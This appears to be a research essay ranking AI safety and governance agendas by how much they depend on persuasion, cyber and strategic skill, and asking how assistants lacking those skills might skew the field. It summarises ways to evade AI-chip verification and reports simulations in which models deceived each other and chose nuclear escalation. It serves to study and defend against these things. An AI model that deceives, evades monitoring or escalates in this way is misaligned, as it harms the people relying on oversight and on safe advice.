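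A reduced assistant could do a lot of this work. It could compile data on chip sales and factory output, estimate the cost of inspections, and calculate how much unexplained chip time is too much.

### Ways to cheat

A state could hide chips or misuse the ones it has declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might slow a training run by 20% so that it looks like ordinary use, or extract the secret key a chip uses to report its location. It might also spread one run across several smaller data centres. Researchers need strategic skill to anticipate such moves and cyber skill to carry out the technical ones in a trial.

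Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If each layer independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it with probability 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. A single flaw that defeated all three technical layers would reduce that to 78%.

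Such a flaw is serious because the cheater may be a state with excellent hackers, and a chip supplier could plant a back door. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they call for trial attacks on the designs. A reduced assistant could list known attacks and write requirements for a monitoring device, but security specialists would have to try to break the prototype.

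The layers that rely on people require a model of how people behave. If each of 200 people on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. Doubling each person's chance to 1% raises this to 87%. Any assistant can do this arithmetic, but judging whether a reward, or asylum for an engineer's family, would double the chance requires an understanding of fear and loyalty. The calculation also assumes that the 200 people decide independently, and a state would choose its most loyal staff.

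### Staying in, drafting and negotiating

Detection deters a state only if being caught costs enough. Let G be what the state gains from a secret project that succeeds, L what it loses if caught, and p the probability of being caught. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, p has to exceed 50%. If a government believes superintelligence is worth nine times what it would lose from sanctions, p has to exceed 90%. The six layers in the example would then be enough, but the three that rely on people would not be enough alone.

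G and L are hard to estimate because they depend on what a few leaders believe about AI and about each other. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and putting pressure on others with sanctions and export controls. They expect each rival to assume that the other is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how to respond to a violation, and Baker and colleagues mostly leave it out too. Much of the detailed work on verification therefore does not cover the questions that need the most strategic skill.

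Drafting treaty text is more routine. Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty with commentary and comparisons to existing agreements. They used language models for background research and some drafting, but people wrote the vast majority of the final text and reviewed all of it. A reduced assistant could compare clauses with earlier arms-control treaties and check that each term keeps the same meaning throughout. It would be worse at finding loopholes, because that requires reading the text as a party that intends to obey only its letter. For example, a treaty that covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards gives a state a reason to learn to train models on graphics cards.

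| Step | What a reduced assistant could do | Skill that people would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor chips | Collect data, estimate costs, set error margins | Cyber, to attack the monitoring devices |
| Foresee cheating | List published methods | Strategic and cyber |
| Keep parties in | Calculate with given values | Strategic, to estimate those values |
| Draft the treaty | Compare laws, check consistency | Strategic, to find loopholes |
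| Negotiate | Prepare background papers | Strategic and persuasion |

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Ordinary AI systems have become good at forecasting, which is one part of governance research. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, which is the kind of question governance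 researchers want answered.

A single tournament is weak evidence about who forecasts best, since luck helps decide the top places in a large field. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares the tournaments to exhibition matches, even though its author, a forecaster, works with Preseen, one of the companies that build these systems. It attributes the systems' success mainly to the amount of analysis they can do. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take the author a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

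If he is right, forecasting may depend less on strategic skill than it seems. An assistant that can't outmanoeuvre anyone could still look up how often legislatures pass bills of a certain kind. Companies already pay for such work. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic gives a large American firm likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government.

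Choosing a policy requires conditional forecasts. A minister needs to know how many dangerous models companies will release if a licensing law passes, and how many if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If countries tend to pass strict laws after an accident, strict laws will coincide with danger whether or not they reduce it.

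### AI in simulated crises

Simulated crises test strategic skill more directly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

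The models deceived each other and often predicted each other well. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. It won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, largely because GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its games without a deadline, became far more aggressive when there was one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and thought that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

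Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. A diplomat rehearsing treaty talks with these models would face an opponent that never makes concessions, although real treaties consist largely of them.

These results may reflect the game's design as much as the models' behavior. Every game produced a winner, the deadlines varied along with the scenarios, and no people played for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared earlier models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. So far, the evidence suggests that AI can reason about an opponent in detail and still misjudge what the opponent will do when the stakes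 change. Removing strategic skill from AI would deprive governments of advice they shouldn't yet rely on.

### AI in policy analysis

Le and colleagues tested models on tasks closer to a policy analyst's daily work. They collected the full text of 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents, and people annotated 679 cases with the parties involved, what those parties did and how the policy affected them. A model had to predict whether a measure would pass, which of 34 kinds of party it would materially affect, and whether it would help or harm each one. They trained models on measures from before 2024 and tested them on later ones.

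They also compared predictions from a single model that considered all the parties together with predictions from separate agents that each played one party, with or without exchanging messages. Further training on the historical record gave the best predictions of who gains and who loses. This is encouraging for a reduced assistant because it suggests that data about past policies can replace some of the skill of imagining oneself as a lobbyist. However, the three main scores don't measure how each party responded, which is where strategic skill should matter most.

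The study also gives reason to be wary of less careful simulations. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. Fifteen of those studies judged their results only by whether they seemed plausible.

### Does governance research need persuasion?

Advocacy needs persuasion because someone has to convince ministers to agree to a treaty. Scher and colleagues have drafted one, but they say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and it has no effect until governments want it.

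Much governance research, such as calculating how many chips fit in a container or comparing two countries' laws, doesn't require persuasion skill. But researchers do need to understand how people behave, because they have to predict whether engineers will report a secret project and which inspections a government would refuse. Removing persuasion skill from an AI model may damage this understanding too, since knowing what would change an official's mind is most of what a persuader needs. The removal could also make policy papers worse, because they consist mainly of facts and evidence, which did much of the persuading in the British political experiments.

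An assistant that lacks the skill could get some of the missing knowledge from records of votes, lobbying and past treaties. Records help less when a policy has no precedent. For example, no state has ever agreed to let a rival inspect all its AI chips, so predicting the reaction to such a proposal requires a general understanding of people and institutions.

Policy briefs are part research and part advocacy. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tests how well language models turn scientific papers into briefs. One of its examples calls existing rules "ill-suited" to generative AI, which both summarises a finding and argues for new rules. An assistant without persuasion skill might write a duller brief, but an official reading it would have less reason to worry about manipulation.

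### Should AI do this work?

The best argument for letting AI do governance research is lack of time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, which could compress years of progress into months. It calls on policymakers to act urgently to observe and constrain the process. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined need years of development. If governance research continues at human speed, governments may have to negotiate before anyone knows which promises they can verify.

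The main argument against is that political judgement is hard to check. A government can't sign the same treaty twice to see whether different advice would have worked better. If both sides in a negotiation consult similar models, they may also make the same mistake about each other. An AI that advises on AI regulation is made by one of the companies that the regulation would bind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for clear red lines on how much authority people cede to AI systems within a single large project to build advanced AI.

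These dangers come mostly from relying on an AI's judgement, and much less from letting it collect data, compare laws or estimate costs. Forecasts fall in between, because a government can eventually check them against events and can look at the forecaster's record. An assistant with reduced capabilities would leave the most delicate decisions to people, whether or not they had planned to make them. The drawback is that those decisions would take as long as they do now, and in an emergency they may delay everything else.

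### Scores

| Skill | Score | Stage that sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2 | Getting it adopted |
| Cyber | 1 | Checking |
| Strategic | 3 | All four |

Persuasion scores 2 because governance research needs it mainly at the approval stage, like the transit system in the original scale. Knowledge of people also helps at earlier stages. A reader who thinks researchers have to judge at every step what officials will accept could reasonably give it a 3.

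Cyber skill scores 1 because it matters mainly for testing the devices that monitor chips, and most governance research doesn't involve them. The score would be 2 for someone who works only on verification.

Strategic skill scores 3 even on the narrow definition. Researchers need it to choose rules that companies can't easily evade, to foresee cheating, to find loopholes in a draft and to negotiate. If models trained on past policies can predict responses as well as they predict gains and losses, the narrow score could fall to 2. The broad score would stay at 3, because a treaty meant to last for decades requires long-range planning from the start.

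## The ranking and how far it can be trusted

Threat modelling and governance research depend on the removed skills much more than the other four agendas do, and formal verification depends on them least. The scores and the order are our own judgement, and the table uses the narrow definition of strategic skill.

| Place | Agenda | Persuasion | Cyber | Strategic | Highest | Sum | Stage that sets the highest score |
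|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Choosing the question |
| 2 | Mechanistic interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Doing the work |
| 3= | Conceptual theory of agents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Checking |
| 3= | Debate | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Doing the work |
| 5 | Governance research | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | All four |
| 6 | Threat modelling | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Choosing the question, doing the work and checking |

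### Adding the scores or taking the highest

Agendas can be ranked by the sum of their three skill scores, which treats the skills as interchangeable, or by their highest score, which treats the lack of one skill as enough to block the work. No two agendas swap places between these rankings, but some tie in only one of them. Interpretability ties with agent theory and debate by sum, and with formal verification by highest score. Governance ties with threat modelling by highest score.

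An agenda's highest score fits the proposal better than its sum does. Interpretability and agent theory both have a sum of 3, but interpretability has three scores of 1, each of which means that the work can go on without the skill. Agent theory's sum comes mainly from a 2, which means that one stage needs the skill, so losing these skills would hurt agent theory more.

A sum can also count the same work twice. Suppose designing a simulated attack takes a quarter of a project and needs both cyber and strategic skill. People have to take back that quarter whether the assistant lacks one of the skills or both. The highest score undercounts the work when different skills block different stages. If one missing skill blocks 10% of the work and another blocks a separate 20%, people take back 30%, but the highest score reflects only the 20%. The table therefore orders the agendas by highest score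 and uses the sum to break ties.

Agent theory and debate remain tied because each has a 2, a 1 and a 0. The order of the last two agendas, governance and threat modelling, is also a close call. Governance needs strategic skill at all four stages, which is a reason to put it last. We put threat modelling last instead because people can't always take over the work that the assistant can no longer do. A policy analyst can still look for loopholes in a treaty at the pace analysts worked before they had the assistant, but UK AISI's engineers doubted that a routine review would have found the five-step weakness that an AI model found in their platform.

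### How much the order could change

A reasonable reader could change at least one score in every agenda. If we make the changes suggested for each agenda one at a time, the sums of the first four stay between 2 and 4. Governance ranges from 5 to 7 and threat modelling from 6 to 8, so both always score higher than the first four.

The order within the first four is much less certain. Someone who regards the program that exploits JustBot as an ordinary counterexample would give agent theory a strategic score of 1, which would put it level with formal verification. Someone who wants assistants to take part in debates themselves would give debate a 3 for persuasion, making its highest score equal to governance's.

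Changing the scores one at a time tests only for errors in individual scores. If we have misjudged how much persuasion skill matters in general, several scores are wrong in the same direction, and this test would not reveal it.

### If long-range planning goes too

Under the broad definition, every strategic score rises by one except governance's, which is already at the maximum. The average rises from 1.5 to 2.3. Agent theory moves up to join governance and threat modelling because its highest score becomes 3.

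If people took planning back from the assistant, every agenda would lose speed, and the differences between agendas would probably shrink. For example, if people keep 10% of the work in one agenda and 40% in another, and the assistant does the rest ten times as fast, the speed-ups are 5.3 and 2.2, a ratio of 2.4. If planning is another 20% of the work in both and goes back to people, the speed-ups fall to 2.7 and 1.6, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

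The scale does not capture all of this loss. Governance researchers would have to do more of the work, but governance still scores 3 because that is the worst score on the scale.

### Differences inside an agenda

Every agenda contains some tasks that need almost none of the removed skills and others that need one of them throughout.

| Agenda | A task that scores about 0 | A task that scores 2 or 3 |
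|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Prove that a program meets a given specification | Define manipulation for a chatbot's specification |
| Interpretability | Label a feature for informal French | Audit a model that tries to detect audits |
| Agent theory | Write a finished proof in Lean | Find an agent that exploits a new definition |
| Debate | Build a tool that checks quotations | Predict how a debater could mislead human judges |
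| Governance | Calculate how much chip time is unexplained | Predict how a rival state will cheat |
| Threat modelling | Count the steps a model completed | Design a network with a hidden route through it |

Formal verification has one of the widest ranges of scores. For persuasion, a proof scores 0 and defining manipulation scores 3. That 3-point difference is larger than the 2-point difference between the highest scores of formal verification (1) and threat modelling (3) as whole agendas.

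Our rough estimates for a test like The Last Ones vary just as much. A reduced assistant could do 92% of the work of writing the test software but only 20% of designing the tasks. Shah's claim that the task determines how much an AI has to model people therefore applies within agendas as well as between them. An agenda's place in the ranking mostly reflects its usual mix of tasks, so a laboratory deciding what to give a reduced assistant should look at the task first.

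### Dependence and checkability

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith orders research by how well people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number-go-up" work, which tracks progress with a single measure, such as how often a model flatters its users. In normal science, researchers can test ideas by experiment or check them with mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and no later result shows whether they were right. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

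Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating work that has experiments or formal proof, because people have been good at judging science and poor at judging philosophy. He counts most experiments on AI models as normal science. These experiments have an advantage over those in biology, since researchers can read and change a network's internals directly and run experiments at computer speed. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is generally pessimistic about judging an AI's alignment research but makes an exception for interpretability.

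Carlsmith's conceptual category includes theories of agency, threat models, overall strategies and the first proposals for debate, which nobody could test when they appeared in 2018. He also includes the part of formal work that involves deciding whether a theorem's definitions capture the intended idea.

By this criterion, formal verification, interpretability and debate are now easier to check than agent theory, governance and threat modelling. In eight of the nine pairs that combine one of the first three agendas with one of the last three, the agenda that is easier to check also has a lower maximum score for dependence. Debate and agent theory, the ninth pair, have the same maximum score.

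Threat modelling arguably belongs with the easier agendas, because tests of dangerous capabilities are experiments. Grouping it with them weakens the agreement. There are then eight pairs, of which five agree, two are tied and one disagrees.

The two rankings agree partly because of our scoring method, which can give an agenda a higher persuasion score at the adoption stage if its results are hard to check. They also agree because people and opponents react to what researchers do. This makes experiments on them hard to repeat, whereas an interpretability researcher can run the same network many times. Predicting those reactions also takes the skills that the proposal removes.

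Agent theory ranks differently by the skills it needs than by how hard it is to check. Its highest score for persuasion and cyber skill is 1, the same as for formal verification and interpretability, but it is among the hardest agendas to check. An assistant without those two skills could produce hundreds of new definitions of agency, far more than theorists could judge.

Writing exploits, by contrast, needs cyber skill throughout, but anyone can run an exploit and see whether it works. Carlsmith likewise expects AI work on cybersecurity, forecasting and chip monitoring to be easier to evaluate than conceptual alignment research. A laboratory therefore has to consider how easily people can check the assistant's work on a task, as well as how much the task depends on persuasion, cyber or strategic skill, which affects how much of it the assistant can do.

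Carlsmith also considers Yudkowsky's argument that an AI doing alignment research has to understand human psychology, game theory and computer security. These subjects correspond closely to the three removed skills, so the argument threatens the whole proposal. It is convincing for the field as a whole but much less so for a single agenda, since only threat modelling scores at least 2 on all three skills. Carlsmith agrees that narrower scientific work would be safer in this respect. He still thinks the extra risk is worth taking, partly because today's leading models have already been trained on text about these subjects.

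### Does experimental work rest on conceptual insight?

One objection is that experiments can check less than they seem to. John Wentworth, some of whose replies to Carlsmith appear in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, argues that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual insight. For example, when he looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

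Wentworth believes the shorter figure comes from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assuming that it leaves mainly because the cells reabsorb it. He thinks it mostly drifts out. He imagines a researcher called Emma who accepts only what she can test. She repeats both experiments, gets the same two numbers and concludes that biology is messy. It doesn't occur to her that one of the experiments doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

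Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research under this definition because it made predictions that others could test. Biologists could probably also test an AI's suggestion that the chemical drifts out of the gap before the cells reabsorb it.

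Wentworth was not satisfied, because researchers can usually check an omission that an AI points out in a paper, but nobody can verify that there are none when the AI says the paper looks fine. Carlsmith answered that developers face the same difficulty when they want AI to suggest better ways of building AI, so they have a strong incentive to solve it. Wentworth roughly agreed, but added that if heavy training by trial and reward doesn't make AI good at conceptual work, he wouldn't expect it to make AI very good at normal science either.

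Carlsmith's definition still holds for the example, but Wentworth's point about omissions narrows the gap between experimental and conceptual agendas. In interpretability, a careful experiment can confirm that a feature responds to certain texts while everyone misunderstands what the feature does. Wentworth assumes by default that researchers who publish machine learning experiments are not measuring what they think they are.

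The objection is weaker against the dependence scores. Noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing takes good research judgement, which assistants often lack, but does not usually take skill at persuasion, hacking or outmanoeuvring an opponent.

### An experiment that could replace the scores

A direct test would give the same research tasks from all six agendas to models that differ only in which of the three skills they have. Commercial models such as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ too much in other ways for this.

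*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising way to build the models. The method adds small modules to a network, one for each subject a developer may want to remove. When the network trains on cybersecurity text, the cyber module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Switching off the cyber module after training removes most of what the network learned about cybersecurity.

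The result is scored by how much of its training an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well, so a score of 0.6 means 60% of its training. In a trial on children's stories, the topics that were kept scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered text. One topic that was switched off fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. The method's results were also close to those of filtering on real subjects, including cybersecurity and virology, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

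A single training run with three modules, for persuasion, cyber and strategic skill, would yield eight versions of one model. But nobody has built the persuasion or strategy modules. The existing cyber module was trained on research papers, which probably contain more information about attacks than instructions for carrying them out. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, and models of that size are too weak for serious research anyway.

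Persuasion would be especially hard to separate out, but finer filtering might help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. In their test case, medicine, this did less damage to harmless abilities for the same loss of medical skill. The same approach might remove a sales pitch from a useful article, if a classifier could recognise it.

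Removing an ability could also distort the results by making the model worse in general. *SCALPEL* (2026) removed abilities one at a time from an already trained model with a billion parameters. Removing translation lowered translation accuracy from 82.5% to 57.5% without lowering the model's overall score. Removing language generation lowered accuracy at that task from 100% to 77.8%, but also lowered the overall score from 0.497 to 0.415. Removing persuasion would probably be more like removing language generation than removing translation.

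The experiment therefore needs a control version that has lost something irrelevant to the tasks. Roland and colleagues already have a module for the programming language Lisp, which could be switched off for this purpose. If switching off persuasion hurts research performance no more than switching off Lisp does, the loss of persuasion probably didn't cause the drop.

Researchers need about 95 attempts with a skill and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 40% at the 5% significance level. Each skill is present in four of the eight versions, so 24 attempts per version are enough for each agenda. Six agendas would take 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 attempts, plus those for the placebo. This assumes that the effect of losing one skill doesn't depend on which others are missing, and testing that assumption would take more attempts.

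Grading would be easy for proofs but difficult for treaties and new concepts. A persuasive model might also get better marks for equally good work, which would make persuasion look more useful for research than it is. Tasks with known answers would avoid much of this problem. Agent theorists could supply flawed definitions that they have already found ways to exploit, and governance researchers could use policies that companies and governments responded to after the model's training ended. Graders should not know which version of the model produced the work, and the team should record how many hours people spend on each task, because those hours determine the speed-up.

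If our ranking is right, removing cyber skill would hurt threat modelling most, removing strategic skill would hurt governance most, and removing either would barely affect proofs from a fixed specification. If removing strategic skill hurt agent theory no more than removing skill in Lisp did, we would rank agent theory lower, alongside formal verification.

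## Whether reduced assistants would tilt the field

If our ranking is roughly right, reduced assistants would speed up proofs and experiments on models more than threat modelling or governance research. Alignment research would then shift towards the work these assistants do well.

In the mildest form of tilt, the same people work on the same agendas, but some agendas produce much more than before. In a stronger form, students, researchers and grant money follow the results, and the slower agendas lose people. In a third form, researchers come to regard the problems their assistants can handle as the important ones. A laboratory might stop asking whether its model could manipulate a regulator, for example, because no benchmark measures it. This shift in priorities is probably the hardest to reverse, because people don't try to correct a neglect they no longer notice.

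### Three agendas with assumed numbers

The table applies the speed-up formula to three hypothetical agendas that start with equal numbers of staff and equal research output. In each, reduced assistants take over part of the work and do it ten times as fast as people did. The shares of work that people keep are assumptions, not estimates for particular agendas.

| | Fast agenda | Middle agenda | Slow agenda |
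|---|---|---|---|
| Work that people keep | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Speed-up | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Share of output before | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of output after | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Share of staff that would make outputs equal | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The slow agenda's output grows by more than half, but its share of the field's output falls by more than half. Whether anyone should respond depends on how the results of the three agendas combine.

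If safety needs all three agendas equally, the slowest one limits the overall gain to 1.6. Moving people between agendas until the three outputs are equal raises the gain to 2.6. If any one agenda could solve the problem alone, everyone should join the fastest one, for a gain of 6.9.

In an intermediate case, doubling the output of any one of the three agendas increases overall progress by the same proportion, so progress is the geometric mean of the three outputs. The gain is then 3.1 if nobody moves, and equal staffing is best however much the speed-ups differ. Moving people to equalise the outputs would lower the gain to 2.6. The best staffing can therefore leave output very uneven across agendas.

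Real agendas partly replace and partly complement each other. Interpretability and debate overlap, because both can help catch a model that gives dishonest answers. Threat modelling is harder to replace, because researchers on the other agendas use it to decide what to look for. Similarly, a chip-monitoring device that has been proven secure is of little use without an agreement that requires it. We think this is a reason to move some people towards threat modelling and governance.

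Better assistants would increase the tilt. If they did their share of the work instantly, the fast agenda would produce 80% of the output and the slow one 7%. The slow agenda's speed-up would rise only from 1.6 to 1.7, because people would still do 60% of its work at the old pace.

Most of the tilt would probably occur with full assistants too. If full assistants left people with 5%, 20% and 40% of the work, the output shares would be 55%, 28% and 17%, close to the 62%, 24% and 14% with reduced assistants. Removing the skills has a larger effect on total progress. If all three agendas are needed and people are allocated optimally among them, full assistants give a gain of 3.4, compared with 2.6 for reduced ones.

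### AI and the breadth of other sciences

Evidence from other sciences suggests that researchers who use AI study a somewhat narrower range of topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract and identified about 311,000 (0.75%) that used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

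Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to begin leading projects, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

To measure breadth, the team represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They sampled papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to the paper farthest from it. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics in over 70% of the more than 200 scientific subfields the team compared. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular problems without building much on each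 other's work.

Hao and colleagues examined why AI spread in some topics and not others. A topic's earlier impact and its funding made almost no difference, but the availability of data seemed to matter a lot. In alignment research, an automatic score might have a similar effect, because an assistant can test hundreds of methods against it.

The study can't fully establish that AI caused these differences. Productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, although the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, not assistants that write code and plan experiments. The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't show that any science as a whole became narrower.

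For alignment, the career results may matter more than the narrowing. If researchers in the fast agendas publish more and lead projects sooner, students have a good reason to join them, and those agendas will gain a larger share of the field's researchers as well as its output.

### What safety researchers study now

Safety research already favours work that a computer can score. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 on safety. They mainly argue that the field ignores harm to Black people, but their counts also show what safety researchers work on.

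| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight, the category closest to debate | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Technical governance and policy | 28 | 1.3% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |

Of the safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. This is consistent with researchers choosing to study what they can measure, though it could also reflect what these conferences tend to accept.

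The count misses a lot of work. Governance researchers and government testers often publish reports instead of conference papers, and Silva and Oduro put verification in a separate class for reliability. The models classified papers using only their titles and abstracts.

An agenda can lose share without shrinking, as agent foundations did. It fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its number of papers went from 6 to about 8, while the total grew from 34 to 1,282. A tilt in output would look the same, with an agenda losing share while publishing about as much as before.

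AI companies show a similar preference. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), 255 of the 1,272 papers on generative AI they published between January 2020 and March 2025 concerned safety and reliability. The companies focused mostly on testing, evaluation and alignment, and throughout the period gave low priority to governance and the risks that appear after a model's release.

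Delaney and colleagues examined 80 company papers and found that 39% were about improving human feedback, 24% were about interpretability, and none were about interactions between AI systems. They also note that interpretability suits universities because researchers can do it without the largest models and can easily publish the results.

Reduced assistants would only partly reinforce these preferences. Companies publish very little formal verification research, but it could become a much larger part of the field if assistants made proofs easy to produce. Governance and threat modelling could still fall further behind.

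### How a tilt could do harm

A slow alignment agenda may run out of time. In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith conceded that capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Assistants without persuasion, cyber or strategic skill could widen that gap, because they could still help a great deal with training stronger models, which is largely programming and measurement. New dangers might then appear faster than threat modellers could describe them, even if assistants made their work perhaps twice as fast.

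A tilt could also make developers too confident. They might accept the kind of convincing but mistaken assessment that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about, and release a model without knowing it is misaligned.

Suppose a model could cause a disaster in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 2%. The total risk is about 18%. Fast agendas then reduce seven of these risks to 0.2% each, while the other three stay at 2% because the agendas that address them are slow. The total risk falls to about 7%. A developer who assumed that all ten had improved equally would estimate it at about 2%.

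The research in this example has still cut the risk by more than half. The tilt does harm only if the mistaken estimate changes a decision, such as when a developer releases a model because it estimates the risk at 2%, but would have held it back at 7%. A developer can reduce this danger by listing the risks that nobody has studied alongside those that its researchers have reduced. But threat modellers have to write that list, and the tilt would mean fewer threat modellers and less interest in what they wrote.

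Extra output is also less valuable if nobody checks it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot survey in which none of the alignment papers contained independent verification. The pilot is weak evidence about the field, and other researchers may have repeated some of the work later. But if assistants multiply the number of papers and people keep checking them at the same pace, the share of confirmed results will fall.

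### Using fast experiments to automate the rest

Carlsmith gives the best reason to accept a tilt, at least for a while. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that faster experiments and proofs would help people automate conceptual research as well. His reasoning has four steps:

1. People can check experiments and proofs fairly well, so they can safely automate this work first.
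2. Much of it concerns how to check AI. Researchers can test, for example, whether weak judges can supervise strong models and whether good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.
3. The results improve people's ability to judge an AI's conceptual work.
4. People can then automate the conceptual work too.

Experiments can test methods for judging work even in philosophy. Carlsmith suggests planting errors in philosophical arguments and seeing whether a judge with AI help catches them. Researchers could also ask AI to predict what will happen in a small simulated society, then run the simulation to check the prediction. Carlsmith thinks most of the work needed to automate conceptual research may be experimental.

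This argument holds only partly if assistants continue to lack these skills. Better checking could help people trust an AI's conceptual work, but a reduced assistant can't do some of that work. Theorists could better judge an assistant's definitions of agency, but governance researchers would benefit less, because a better way of judging treaty loopholes doesn't help when the assistant can't find them.

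The argument is stronger if the removal is temporary. Experiments might convince a developer that a full assistant is safe enough for the slow agendas. Suppose that these experiments would take people four years, and that reduced assistants speed them up by a factor of 2.7, to a year and a half. A slow agenda with six years of work left would finish in 3.8 years if it kept its reduced assistants, which speed it up by a factor of 1.6. If it received full assistants after a year and a half, and that factor rose to 2.2, it would finish in 3.2 years.

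That is a useful but modest gain, and it depends on the experiments succeeding. Some of them involve debate and similar methods, so removing persuasion skill would slow part of the research that could justify restoring it.

### Training AI to seek the truth

Clymer (2025) gives another reason for optimism in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*. He responds to the objection that people who don't know how to align AI can only train it to repeat their own bad ideas. He proposes that graders score AI agents on how they reach their conclusions, for example how well they revise their beliefs given new evidence.

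Graders would avoid questions on which they already have strong opinions. Clymer's example of a suitable question is how student-loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them research and debate important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Developers could test the agents by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether the agents rediscover the main results in various fields.

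If this worked, people could get help with research they can't yet judge, and a tilt towards checkable work would matter less. But Clymer wants agents that improve their beliefs as well as the best humans can. Reduced assistants would fall short of that standard on questions about hackers, rival states or manipulation. Having several of them debate wouldn't help much, because they would all lack the same skills and might overlook the same attack.

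Clymer's test could show how serious this is. Developers could train a reduced model and a full one on text from before 2026 and ask both how a cybersecurity test might go wrong. If only the full model predicted that agents would break into real companies' systems, the missing skills would be the likely reason.

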